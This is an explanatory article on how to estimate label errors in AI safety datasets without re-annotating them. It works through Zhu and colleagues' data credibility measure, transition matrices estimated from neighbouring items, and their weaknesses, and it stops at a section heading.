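# Estimating how far a dataset's labels can be trusted without re-annotating all of them

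## Why labels need checking and what an estimate has to deliver

A labelled dataset is a collection of items, each with a recorded answer to some question about it. In AI safety, the items are mostly short texts, such as comments on a news site or exchanges between a person and a chatbot. The question is usually whether the text is harmful, and the answer is "safe" or "unsafe". Answers may come from hired raters, programs or language models. The recorded answer is the item's *given label*. The *true label* is the answer that a correct application of the labelling rule would give. It is usually unobserved, and careful people sometimes disagree about it. An item whose given label differs from its true label is a *label error*.

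The AI company Anthropic published a set of conversations in which people had tried to talk a chatbot into harmful replies. In one short exchange labelled "harmful", a user writes "I just need help coming up with a plan", and the assistant asks what the user needs and offers to help. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, list this exchange among the errors their software found. The original dataset has one harmfulness score for each whole conversation, but Zhu and colleagues cut the conversations into single exchanges and gave each exchange its conversation's label. The error seems to have come from this step, so the original score may well have been right for the whole conversation and become wrong only when applied to a harmless part of it.

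Developers use safety labels for training and evaluation. In training, a chatbot learns from conversations marked safe, or a filter learns to tell safe texts from unsafe ones. An unsafe conversation marked safe then becomes an example for the chatbot to imitate. In evaluation, the labels on a fixed set of items, called a benchmark, serve as the answer key for scoring a model, so a wrong label makes a correct verdict count as a mistake. Evaluation is much the more common purpose. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets and found that 112 were created for benchmarking or evaluation, while only six consisted of good conversations written for training. It also found that 34 of the 59 datasets published in 2024 took some or all of their material from older ones, so old label errors can carry over into new benchmarks.

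### The price of checking everything

The obvious remedy is to have several people label every item again. *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* includes a price for this in the case of Civil Comments, a collection of about two million comments from news sites that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, released with labels for toxicity and six related categories. Jigsaw spent 1.5 cents on each judgement. Ten annotations per comment in each category would then cost

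2,000,000 comments × 7 categories × 10 annotations × $0.015 = $2,100,000,

or roughly two million dollars.

The figure depends heavily on its assumptions. Jigsaw showed each comment to between 3 and 10 raters, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, and showed some comments to far more. Three annotations per comment instead of ten would reduce the cost to $630,000. The figure also assumes a separate payment for each category. If one payment covered all seven, ten annotations per comment would cost about $300,000, which is still a lot to spend on a dataset that its users download for free.

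Time can be as much of an obstacle as money. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a benchmark of scanned document pages, took seven annotators about two years. Of the 144 datasets that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, 42 have at most a thousand entries, few enough for a small team to read them all. Another 21 have 100,000 entries or more, and their users have to rely on some kind of estimate.

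### Four tasks that people run together

"Checking the labels" can mean at least four things, and a method that works well for one may be of little use for another.

Rating a whole dataset produces one number for the collection. A developer choosing between two training sets could use that number without knowing which items are mislabeled in either.

*Ranking single labels* means giving each item a *label score*, a number used to rank items by how well other evidence supports their given labels. A reviewer with limited time can then start with the least supported labels. *Annotation Error Detection* (2022) distinguishes scorers, which produce these scores, from flaggers, which mark each item as a likely error or not. Choosing a cut-off turns a scorer into a flagger, and each item that scores below the cut-off is a *flagged item*.

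*Estimating the error rate* means finding the share of items with wrong labels. This doesn't require ranking the items, since a person can check a random sample and count the wrong labels. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) treats the mislabel rate as a quantity to estimate from audited records.

*Correcting labels* means replacing the given label with a better one. With two classes, knowing that a label is wrong is enough to correct it, but with ten, the corrector still has to find the right label among the other nine.

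An invented example shows how much these tasks can differ. Suppose a dataset holds 10,000 conversations, 600 of them with wrong labels, and an automated method flags 500 items.

| | Label errors | Correct labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 300 | 9,200 | 9,500 |
| Total | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged items that are label errors, here 300 out of 500, or 60%. *Recall* is the share of all label errors that the method flagged, here 300 out of 600, or 50%. The *base rate* is the share of label errors among the items that a person would otherwise review at random, here 600 out of 10,000, or 6%. Precision means little without the base rate. Here it is ten times the base rate, so a reviewer who checks flagged items finds about ten times as many errors in the same time as one who checks items at random. That makes the method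 very good for finding errors on a limited budget.

The same method is rather poor for other purposes. Half the errors stay in the dataset even if a reviewer checks every flag. If a program reverses all 500 flagged labels without review, it corrects 300 and makes 200 correct labels wrong. *Annotation Error Detection* describes the trade-off similarly, noting that low precision increases the inspection work and low recall leaves errors behind.

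Precision is easier to measure than recall. Checking a hundred flagged items gives a fair idea of precision. Recall depends on the errors the method missed, which make up only about 3% of the 9,500 unflagged items, so checking two hundred of those would find perhaps six. *Annotation Error Detection* mentions having experts carefully annotate a subset and estimating recall from that, but such a subset contains so few errors that the estimate is rough.

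It is tempting to skip this work and read the number of flags as the number of errors. In the example the method flagged 5% of the items and the true error rate is 6%, which looks like a near miss. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) gives the relation behind it:

share of items flagged = error rate × recall ÷ precision.

With the numbers above, the true error rate is 6% × 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 5%. The flagged share of 6% is close to this only because precision and recall are close. If both were 20%, the flagged share would equal the true error rate, even though four in five flags would be false. If precision exceeds recall, as it does for a cautious method, the flagged share is lower than the true error rate. In that paper's tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, at least 93% of the counted examples had wrong labels, but the share counted was between 54% and 96%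 of the true error rate.

The shortfall can be much larger for errors made during ordinary annotation. For the test portion of the document benchmark, *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* compares automated estimates of 2.0 to 6.0% with a human review that found a wrong or uncertain label on 11.8% of the pages. Some of that gap comes from the uncertain cases, which the reviewers counted but a program might reasonably not flag. But the automated methods also found only 10.5 to 22.8% of the wrong labels, so low recall must account for much of the gap.

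*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) first put the label error rate at 6% for the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. That estimate came from having people check the images that an automated method had flagged. Experts then checked a sample of the unflagged images, which made up 89% of all images, and judged around 16% of the sampled labels wrong. This added about 0.89 × 16% = 14 percentage points and raised the estimate to nearly 20%, so the first estimate had left out more than two thirds of the errors.

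Published figures for safety datasets need the same care, because they often have different denominators, and even one dataset can have different error rates for different labels. *ATBench* (2026) describes a human audit, before release, of all 1,000 records in a benchmark of AI agents at work. The reviewers changed the safe-or-unsafe verdict on five records, an error rate of 0.5%. They also revised a finer label (the source of the risk, the way the agent failed or the harm that followed) on 129 of the unsafe records, roughly a quarter.

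*CourtGuard* (2026) gives much higher figures, 14.67% for the conversation dataset BeaverTails and 14.44% for ToxicChat, counting a label as wrong only if all three human auditors agreed. But the audit concentrated on items that an automated system had marked as policy violations despite their given labels. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a safety filter, reports that reviewers examined 1,420 apparent failures on public benchmarks and found that 731 of them, or 51.5%, were benchmark mislabels. That is a share of the disagreements between a filter and an answer key, so it does not mean that half the labels in those benchmarks are wrong. Unlike the figures from these two papers, the ATBench figure is an error rate for a whole dataset.

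### The framework of Zhu, Wang, Cheng and Liu

The work that supplied the cost estimate above is also the most direct attempt to cover all four tasks for safety data. Zhaowei Zhu, Jialu Wang, Hao Cheng and Yang Liu posted it in November 2023 and presented it in 2024 at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Their stated aim is a systematic framework for evaluating the credibility of datasets, identifying label errors and measuring how noisy labels affect the models trained on them. They released the software as *Docta*, an open-source tool that, according to its description, "requires no training" and also accepts images and tables.

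An existing language model first turns each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that similar texts lie close together. For each item, the program finds the two nearest neighbours and counts how often the three given labels agree. If neighbours share a true label, any disagreement between their given labels must come from label errors, so the program can use these counts to estimate a *transition matrix*, a table of the probabilities that an item of each true class receives each given label. From the matrix it calculates *data credibility*, a number from 0 to 1 that falls as the matrix moves away from the error-free one, and the number of errors to expect under each given label. It then scores each label by how well the neighbours' labels support it, flags the expected number of errors, starting with the lowest scores, and replaces those labels. Finally,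 Zhu and colleagues train two older language models, BERT and GPT-2, on the original and on the altered labels and compare the results.

None of these components was new. The matrix estimator and the scoring rule come from papers that Zhu and Liu published with other co-authors in 2021 and 2022, and Zhu and colleagues write that the work does not aim to introduce a novel approach to learning from noisy labels. The framework's contribution is to combine the components and apply them to safety data. The interesting question is whether methods that rely on neighbours sharing a true label work on texts where a few words can separate a harmful reply from a harmless one.

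Five sources supplied the data, two of them from Peking University (PKU). Each needed some conversion before it fitted a scheme of two classes.

| Source | Size | What the source records | How it becomes two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw Civil Comments | about 2 million comments | share of raters who saw each of seven kinds of harm | cut-off at 0.3 for toxicity and identity attack, 0.1 for the other five |
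| PKU BeaverTails | over 300,000 exchanges | safe or unsafe | no change |
| PKU SafeRLHF | over 300,000 prompts, each with two responses | a label for each response | each response becomes an item |
| Anthropic Harmless | over 42,000 pairs of conversations | which of the two is more harmless | the more harmless one becomes "harmless", the other "harmful" |
| Anthropic Red-Team | about 40,000 conversations | harmfulness on five levels | the lowest two levels become "harmless", the rest "harmful" |

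Seven of the eleven datasets come from Civil Comments, one for each kind of harm, and the other four sources supply one each. The authors report finding and fixing an average of 6.16% label errors across the datasets, and they claim that the software saves about 90% of the human labour in one checking task. The 6.16% is the share of items flagged, and people verified only some of those flags, so here too the share flagged may differ from the share mislabelled.

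The conversions affect what counts as an error. Under the cut-off for toxicity, a comment that four raters in ten found toxic is labelled "harmful", although most of its raters did not find it toxic. In Anthropic Harmless, both conversations in a pair may be harmful, but the conversion still labels one of them "harmless". Zhu and colleagues attribute most of the noise they measured in that dataset to this splitting of pairs. Their estimates start from the converted labels, so they include both the original raters' mistakes and those introduced by the conversion.

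## A single credibility number for a whole dataset

The framework starts by estimating a dataset's transition matrix, a table with one row for each true class and one column for each given label. *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* gives this one for BeaverTails:

| | Given label "safe" | Given label "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Truly safe | 84.6% | 15.4% |
| Truly unsafe | 11.1% | 88.9% |

On this estimate, 15.4% of the safe exchanges carry the label "unsafe" and 11.1% of the unsafe ones carry the label "safe". Each row adds up to 100%, because every item has some label. In symbols, the entry in row i and column j is

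T_ij = P(given label = j | true label = i).

If every label were right, the table would have 100% on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This is the identity matrix, written I.

The matrix can cover more than two classes. Pang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems*, applied it to quality ratings that language models had given to training examples. The ratings ran from 0 to 5, so the matrix had six classes and 36 entries. Comparing two datasets entry by entry soon becomes awkward, so Zhu and colleagues reduce the matrix to one number based on its distance from the identity matrix.

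### From the matrix to the number

Their definition is

data credibility = 1 − average of ‖T(x) − I‖_F ÷ √(2K).

K is the number of classes. T(x) is the matrix for items with embedding x, since errors may be more common in some kinds of text than in others, and the average is over all items. In practice, Zhu and colleagues assume that one matrix T holds for the whole dataset, so no averaging is needed. The double bars with the F stand for the Frobenius norm, which here is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries of T and I.

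For BeaverTails the four differences are −0.154, 0.154, 0.111 and −0.111. The distance is

√(0.154² + 0.154² + 0.111² + 0.111²) = √0.0721 = 0.268.

With two classes, √(2K) is 2, so the credibility is 1 − 0.268 ÷ 2 = 0.866.

The divisor keeps the result between 0 and 1. A distance can't be negative, so credibility can't exceed 1. Each row's entries are never negative and add up to 1, so a row is furthest from the corresponding row of the identity matrix when all its probability is on one wrong class. Two entries are then off by 1 each, and the squared differences add up to 2. If all K rows are like this, the squared differences add up to 2K, the distance reaches its maximum of √(2K), and the credibility is 0.

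With two classes the formula becomes simpler. If a is the error rate among truly harmless items and b the error rate among truly harmful ones, then

data credibility = 1 − √((a² + b²) ÷ 2).

The square root is a kind of average of the two error rates that leans towards the larger one.

### The values for the eleven datasets

The table gives the two estimated error rates before cleaning, the credibility before and after the program changed the labels it had flagged, and the share of labels it changed.

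| Dataset | Error rate, truly harmless | Error rate, truly harmful | Credibility before | Credibility after | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments: toxicity | 29.7% | 22.7% | 0.736 | 0.800 | 4.82% |
| Civil Comments: severe toxicity | 26.5% | 35.7% | 0.686 | 0.850 | 5.40% |
| Civil Comments: obscene | 36.9% | 27.4% | 0.675 | 0.739 | 2.22% |
| Civil Comments: sexual explicit | 34.1% | 12.7% | 0.743 | 0.864 | 2.35% |
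| Civil Comments: identity attack | 27.1% | 17.9% | 0.770 | 0.863 | 5.74% |
| Civil Comments: insult | 30.4% | 22.0% | 0.735 | 0.796 | 4.39% |
| Civil Comments: threat | 32.9% | 18.4% | 0.733 | 0.863 | 3.95% |
| BeaverTails | 15.4% | 11.1% | 0.866 | 0.924 | 6.96% |
| SafeRLHF | 12.5% | 10.7% | 0.884 | 0.928 | 4.46% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 49.8% | 50.2% | 0.500 | 0.767 | 15.11% |
| Anthropic Red-Team | 17.4% | 18.7% | 0.819 | 0.875 | 12.36% |

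Zhu and colleagues write that cleaning raised the credibility of Civil Comments by nearly 30%, but these numbers don't seem to show a rise that large. The largest rise among the seven Civil Comments datasets is 16.4 points, or 24% of the starting value, for severe toxicity. The average rise is about 10 points.

The rises are also weaker evidence than they look, because the program uses agreement between neighbours both to estimate the matrix and to choose which labels to change. Credibility would therefore tend to go up even if many of the changes were wrong.

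A dataset's overall error rate must lie between the error rates of its two classes. For toxicity, it must therefore be at least 22.7%, yet the program changed only 4.82% of the labels. A similar gap appears in all eleven rows, although the procedure is meant to flag about as many items as the matrix implies. Zhu and colleagues interpret the remaining shortfall in credibility after cleaning as a sign that the program is conservative, but the matrix may instead overstate the errors.

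The paper's spot check allows a rough test of the error rates implied by the matrices. A human annotator who had seen ChatGPT's answers and explanations decided the true labels for 200 items from each of three datasets. The original labels were wrong for about 10.7% of the BeaverTails items, compared with the 11.1 to 15.4% that the matrices imply, and for about 8.5% of the SafeRLHF items, compared with 10.7 to 12.5%. These figures are compatible, because a sample of 200 has a margin of error of roughly four points either way. For toxicity, the check found about 9% errors, far below the 22.7% that the matrix requires.

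The toxicity matrix also conflicts with a simple count of the labels. If 29.7% of harmless comments and 77.3% of harmful ones are labelled toxic, then at least 29.7% of all comments must be labelled toxic, whatever the true mix. But Zhu and colleagues report that 86% of the labels in the original data are "non-toxic", so only 14% can be toxic. The matrix therefore can't be right for the dataset as a whole, which makes the 0.736 hard to trust. The values for BeaverTails and SafeRLHF seem much more reliable.

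### Labels that carry no information

The number can mislead even when the matrix is perfectly accurate. Labels assigned by tossing a coin are worthless, because harmless and harmful items receive each label equally often. Yet both error rates are 50% and the credibility is 0.5, which looks like a middling score.

In Anthropic Harmless, both rows of the matrix are 50.2% and 49.8%, so on this estimate a label gives the user no information about the item. But the original raters weren't labeling at random. They compared pairs of conversations, and splitting those pairs into single labels lost most of the information. When Zhu and colleagues gave the program each pair as one item, with a label for which conversation was more harmful, it flagged only 5.4% of the pairs. The 0.5 therefore describes the converted labels and is little evidence of how reliable the raters were.

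Useless labels can also score below 0.5. If someone marks every item "harmless", one error rate is 0 and the other is 100%, so the credibility is 0.29. Random labels score lower when there are more classes. Labels drawn evenly from six classes score 0.35, and labels drawn evenly from ten score 0.33. A credibility of 0.4 is therefore lower than random labels would score in a two-class dataset, but higher than they would score in a six-class one.

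Some informative labels score worse than coin tosses. If annotators never call a harmless text harmful but miss 80% of the harmful ones, the credibility of their labels is 1 − √(0.8² ÷ 2) = 0.43, even though every text they marked "harmful" is harmful. In the extreme case, a dataset with its two labels accidentally swapped scores 0, although swapping them back recovers every true label. With three classes, a score of 0 can also mean that some true labels can't be recovered. If items of classes A and C always receive label B, and items of class B always receive label A, nobody can separate A from C using the labels alone.

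For two classes, adding the two error rates provides an easy check that the credibility number doesn't. If the sum is 1, the labels carry no information, and if it is above 1, they are negatively correlated with the true classes. The sum is 0.265 for BeaverTails and 1.00 for Anthropic Harmless.

### Why the error rate can be very different

The formula includes each class's error rate but not the class's size. The following invented datasets all have a credibility of 0.90.

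| Dataset | Share truly harmful | Error rate, truly harmless | Error rate, truly harmful | Overall error rate | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.64 |
| B | 5% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.25 |
| C | 5% | 0% | 14.1% | 0.7% | 0.85 |
| D | 5% | 14.1% | 0% | 13.4% | 0.23 |

(The last column is a measure of agreement between annotators, explained below.)

The simplest measure is the overall error rate, the share of all labels that are wrong. In dataset C the mistakes fall on the rare class, so they affect 14.1% of 5%, or 0.7% of all items. In dataset D they fall on the common class and affect nearly twenty times as many. This difference matters a great deal to anyone training a filter on the texts labelled "harmful". All of those labels are right in C, but about 73% are wrong in D, because the mislabelled harmless texts far outnumber the truly harmful ones.

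Giving both classes equal weight, whatever their size, provides a useful warning for safety data, where the harmful class is often rare and is the reason the dataset exists. If 1% of a dataset is harmful and annotators missed all of it, the error rate is only 1%, but the credibility is 0.29. Credibility can't replace the error rate, though, and the effect on a trained model depends on class sizes as well as on how often each class is mislabeled. *When Annotators Disagree* (2026) bounds how far a classifier's expected loss can shift between true and noisy labels, and the bound uses both the class shares and the transition matrix.

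### Errors of different kinds

With more than two classes, credibility also depends on how the errors are spread across the wrong classes. Suppose a dataset has six ratings, from 0 to 5, with 20% errors in every class. If each class's errors all go to one neighbouring rating, the credibility is 0.80. If they are spread evenly over the five wrong ratings, it rises to 0.845, because squaring penalises one large entry more than several small ones. Most users would still prefer the first dataset, where a 5 sometimes becomes a 4 but never a 0. Pang and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's rating errors were mostly between adjacent values, while those of two smaller models varied more.

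*FedAudio* (2022), a benchmark for audio tasks that deliberately adds label errors, describes a transition matrix by its error ratio (the probability that a label is wrong) and its error sparsity (the fraction of off-diagonal entries that are zero). Both rating datasets have an error ratio of 0.2, but the sparsity is 0.8 for the first and 0 for the second. The two measures separate how often labels are wrong from how many different wrong labels the errors are spread across, but they don't show whether a wrong rating is close to the right one.

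A single matrix may also be the wrong way to describe the errors. Suppose half the texts in a dataset are political, and both halves have the same mix of true classes. Annotators mislabel 20% of the harmless political texts and 20% of the harmful non-political ones, and make no other errors. Each half has a credibility of 0.86, and so does the whole dataset, because credibility is defined as an average over items. Pooling the halves into one matrix gives a 10% error rate in both classes and a credibility of 0.90. Pooling can also underestimate credibility when the groups have different mixes of true classes. If nearly all the harmful texts are in one small, badly labelled group, the pooled error rate for harmful texts is close to that group's rate, and the pooled credibility can fall below the average over items.

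The assumption that the matrix doesn't depend on the item may fail in practice, according to *AQuA* (2023), a tool for comparing methods of label assessment. *Noisy Ostracods* (2024) gives some evidence that it does fail. People corrected the labels in its dataset of small crustaceans by hand, so the true matrix was known. A learning method that used this matrix still performed poorly, which suggests that the errors depended on more than the class. Zhu and colleagues note that one can group similar texts and treat the matrix as constant within each group. But the eleven published values rest on one matrix per dataset, and *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025) still makes the same assumption for language-model ratings.

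### Agreement between annotators

Many datasets come with an agreement statistic instead of an error estimate. This statistic indicates how likely other annotators would be to give the same labels, which is different from how likely the labels are to be correct. The simplest version is the share of items on which two annotators agree, but some of that agreement happens by chance. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give the example of two annotators who each put 95% of items in one class. They would agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly below the level expected by chance.

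Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

In another example, two annotators agree on 70 of 100 utterances. One uses the first of two categories for 30% of the utterances and the other uses it for 40%, so chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) ÷ (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, but it is calculated from disagreement. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle more than two annotators, missing labels, and scales on which some disagreements are worse than others.

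The kappa column in the table of invented datasets assumes two annotators who make errors independently at the rates shown. Datasets A and B have the same matrix, credibility and overall error rate, but kappa falls from 0.64 in A to 0.25 in B, where the harmful class is rare. Chance agreement is much higher in B, which leaves less room to do better than chance. A low kappa on safety data may reflect rare harm as much as careless annotation.

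Conversely, a high kappa can hide bad labels. If both annotators treat every swear word as harmful, they can agree perfectly while mislabelling thousands of friendly comments. Artstein and Poesio make the same point about two observers who share a prejudice. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, conclude that standard agreement measures are neither necessary nor sufficient for a high-quality collection. Data credibility is defined by comparing labels with the truth, so it would reflect the shared mistake. The estimated version may well miss it, because it also relies on agreement, in this case between the labels of similar texts.

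### The accuracy of a model trained on the data

A developer can also train a model on part of the dataset and test it on the rest, which measures how well a model can predict labels like these. However, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* points out that when the data is naturally noisy, the test set is noisy too, so a correct prediction counts as an error wherever the label is wrong.

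If the matrix is accurate, a model that always gave the true label would have a measured accuracy between the two diagonal entries. For BeaverTails that range is 84.6 to 88.9%, and BERT, trained on the original labels, reached 88.4%. On the other three conversation datasets, BERT's accuracy was within about two points of the corresponding range, including 49.7% on Anthropic Harmless, where the matrix implies that no model could do better than chance. These results give the conversation matrices some support independent of the neighbour counts, though a mediocre model's own errors could also lower its accuracy.

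High accuracy is weaker evidence of good labels. A model trained on comments labeled by the two annotators who object to every swear word would easily learn their rule, and could score close to 100% on other comments they labeled.

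## Estimating the error pattern from neighbouring items

Data credibility depends entirely on the transition matrix, which is defined using true labels that the user of a dataset doesn't have. Zhu, Song and Liu (2021), in *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to estimate the matrix from the given labels alone. *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* uses their method on its eleven safety datasets.

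Earlier methods mostly relied on anchor points, which are items that almost certainly belong to a particular class. If a text is certainly safe, the chance that it gets the label "unsafe" is the matrix entry for safe texts labelled "unsafe". But these methods need a trained classifier to find anchor points and predict that chance, and there may be few anchor points.

The 2021 method relies instead on *clusterability*, the assumption that an item and its nearest neighbours in the embedding share one true label. It doesn't matter which label they share, and a class can form several separate groups. For example, threats and obscene jokes can both belong to the harmful class and lie far apart, as long as the nearest neighbours of each text are also harmful.

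A language model first turns each text into an embedding (for the safety datasets, the model was a general-purpose public one). For each item, the program finds the two other items whose embeddings point in the most similar direction. It then counts how often each label, each pair of labels and each combination of three labels occurs among an item and its two neighbours. Finally, it searches for the transition matrix and the class shares that would produce those frequencies.

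### A worked example

Suppose that 20% of the items in a dataset of 10,000 are truly unsafe, and that annotators mislabel 10% of the safe items and 30% of the unsafe ones. Every item shares its true label with its two nearest neighbours. Grouping each item with those neighbours gives, on average, these counts:

| "Unsafe" labels in the group | Truly safe groups | Truly unsafe groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
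| 0 | 5,832 | 54 | 5,886 |
| 1 | 1,944 | 378 | 2,322 |
| 2 | 216 | 882 | 1,098 |
| 3 | 8 | 686 | 694 |

The user knows only the totals. A majority vote within each group would give the wrong class for 216 of the groups with two "unsafe" labels and for 378 of the groups with one. The estimator needs only the frequency of each pattern, so it can work without identifying which labels in a group are wrong. These frequencies contain more information than the separate votes.

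Three numbers summarise the totals. A single label is "unsafe" with probability 0.22. An item and its nearest neighbour are both labelled "unsafe" with probability 0.106, and all three members of a group with probability 0.0694. Let p be the share of truly unsafe items, a the chance that a safe item gets the label "unsafe", and u the chance that an unsafe item gets it. If errors are independent, then

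m₁ = (1 − p)a + pu = 0.22

m₂ = (1 − p)a² + pu² = 0.106

m₃ = (1 − p)a³ + pu³ = 0.0694.

These are the *consensus equations* for the label "unsafe". The squares and cubes appear because neighbours have the same true label, so each has the same chance of being labelled "unsafe".

To solve them, write S for the sum a + u and Q for the product a × u. Both a and u are then solutions of x² − Sx + Q = 0. Averaging this equation over the two classes gives m₂ = S·m₁ − Q, and multiplying it by x first gives m₃ = S·m₂ − Q·m₁. Together these yield

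S = (m₃ − m₁m₂) ÷ (m₂ − m₁²) = 0.04608 ÷ 0.0576 = 0.8

Q = S·m₁ − m₂ = 0.176 − 0.106 = 0.07.

The equation x² − 0.8x + 0.07 = 0 has the solutions 0.1 and 0.7. If 0.7 belongs to the unsafe items, 10% of safe items and 30% of unsafe items have wrong labels. The first equation then gives p = (0.22 − 0.1) ÷ (0.7 − 0.1) = 0.2, so the calculation has recovered all three inputs.

The counts of single labels and pairs wouldn't have been enough, because two equations can't fix three unknowns. All of the following datasets have m₁ = 0.22 and m₂ = 0.106:

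| Truly unsafe | Safe items mislabelled | Unsafe items mislabelled | m₃ | Data credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6% | 14.6% | 0% | 0.0893 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 10% | 30% | 0.0694 | 0.78 |
| 30% | 6.3% | 41.3% | 0.0607 | 0.70 |

The third label lets a user tell whether the annotators caught every unsafe item or missed two in five, which the user couldn't do by counting only pairs.

### When the solution is unique

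A matrix is *identifiable* if knowing the exact frequencies is enough to determine it. Zhu and colleagues proved in 2021 that patterns of up to three labels make the matrix identifiable for any number of classes, given clusterability and two other conditions. The matrix must be invertible, which for two classes means that its rows differ, and items of each class must receive the correct label more often than any other single label. The proof extends the idea of the quadratic above by using the frequencies of pairs and triples to derive an equation that every row of the matrix must satisfy. With K classes, only K different rows can satisfy it. *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* cites this proof and a 2023 paper by Liu and co-authors for its statement that groups of three are enough.

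Measured frequencies are never exact, so the program looks for the matrix and class shares whose predicted frequencies come closest to them. For CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues drew 15,000 of the 50,000 training images at random, counted the patterns, repeated this 50 times and averaged the results. They also showed that, in the simplified case where label errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes, the estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so four times as much data would halve it.

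The calculation is more sensitive to counting errors when one class is rare. The divisor in the formula for S is p(1 − p)(u − a)², which equals 0.0576 in the example. If 2% of items were unsafe instead of 20%, the divisor would be about an eighth as large, and the same counting error would distort the result much more. Labels that barely distinguish the two classes have a similar effect, because the divisor depends on the square of the difference between u and a.

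More data can reduce random error, but it can't repair a false premise. The method then gives an increasingly precise wrong answer.

### Neighbours with different true labels

In BeaverTails, a user asks how to hack Amazon to get free books, and the assistant answers that there is no legal way to do so. This exchange is harmless, but it would be unsafe if the assistant had given working instructions. The two versions would share the same prompt and probably many of the same words. A general-purpose embedding may well place them close together, because both are about hacking Amazon.

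Close neighbours with different true labels are likely in SafeRLHF because the two responses to each prompt become separate items that both include the prompt. Their true labels can differ when one response refuses and the other complies.

The estimator treats every disagreement between neighbours as the result of a label error. Suppose all labels in a dataset are right and half the items are unsafe, but an item and its nearest neighbour share a true class in only 90% of pairs. Their labels then disagree in the other 10%. If both classes have the same error rate e, label errors would produce disagreement in 2e(1 − e) of pairs. Setting this equal to 0.10 gives an estimated error rate of 5.3% from pairs alone, although the true rate is zero.

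Adding the third label doesn't remove the problem. If each neighbour independently has a 10% chance of belonging to the other class, all three labels agree in 81% of groups even when every label is correct. An error rate of about 7% would produce the same level of agreement if the neighbours always shared the item's class.

The distortion can be worse for a rare class. Suppose a dataset has perfect labels, 5% of its items are unsafe, and each neighbour of an unsafe item has a 30% chance of being safe. The probabilities of one, two and three "unsafe" labels are then 0.05, 0.035 and 0.0245. The formulas above give a = 0 and u = 0.7, so 30% of unsafe items appear to be mislabelled, and credibility would be 0.79 instead of 1. Harmful texts that resemble harmless ones, such as politely worded threats, could produce this result even if the annotators recognised them all.

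Zhu and colleagues also relax their assumption by letting a neighbour have a small chance of belonging to another class. They expect the estimate to fall between the true matrix and one that counts every such mismatch as a label error. The 5 to 7% above fits this, since it lies between the true rate of 0 and the 10% mismatch. The bias is therefore limited when mismatches are rare, but a user needs some idea of how common they are.

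The table gives the 2021 paper's measurements of the share of images that had the same true class as both of their nearest neighbours, for embeddings from networks trained on labels of different quality. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Labels used to train the network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 20% wrong | 88–89% | 83–84% |
| 40% wrong | 78–80% | 65–68% |

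The top row is of little use for judging safety data, because its network had already learned from the true labels to separate the classes, whereas the safety datasets were embedded with a general model. Even the 20% row comes from a network trained on the task, and more than one in ten of its groups still included a neighbour of the wrong class.

Still, the estimator can tolerate some failures. On CIFAR-10 with labels that Zhu and colleagues collected from paid annotators, the estimated matrix put an average of about 5 percentage points of each row's probability in the wrong columns. That seems accurate enough to tell a fairly clean dataset from a very noisy one, but it would be a large error for a dataset with only 5% wrong labels.

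### Minimal pairs

A *minimal pair* is two examples that are identical except for the part that decides the label. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built six datasets from such pairs. In one pair, a user asks which home printer can produce passable twenty-pound notes, and in the harmless version the user asks about stage money. In another dataset, the two examples in each pair show the same content and differ only in the policy clause it might violate.

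They built these datasets partly because many public ones were too easy. In those, the label can often be predicted from the words alone, and a probe (a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations) scored almost perfectly after training on 32 examples. This is mildly encouraging for neighbour methods, because if harmful and harmless texts use different words, their embeddings are more likely to be far apart.

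Minimal pairs have the opposite property, since an item's nearest neighbour will often be its twin, which has the other label. Suppose it always is, and every label is right. Half the labels are then "unsafe" (m₁ = 0.5), but an item and its nearest neighbour are never both "unsafe" (m₂ = 0). No transition matrix can produce this pattern, because under the consensus equations m₂ can't be smaller than m₁², which is 0.25 here. The matrix that fits the pair equations most closely has 50% in every entry, which describes random labels, even though every label here is right.

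The embedding might still contain the information needed to tell the twins apart. Wu and Wei used a million labels from a dataset of true and false statements to train a probe on a model with 72 billion parameters. Its error was 0.056, meaning it would rank a false statement and a true one in the wrong order about 6% of the time. But the probe learned from labels which features mattered, whereas a nearest-neighbour search has no such guidance, so the large amount of text the twins share can outweigh the few words that matter.

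A user who knows which items belong together can keep twins apart fairly easily, for example by excluding other responses to the same prompt from the search. Random sampling also helps, because the 2021 method looks for neighbours only within each sample. With 15,000 items drawn from 50,000, an item's twin would be in the same sample only about 30% of the time. Neither remedy helps when unrelated texts are similar but have different true labels.

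### Errors that neighbours share

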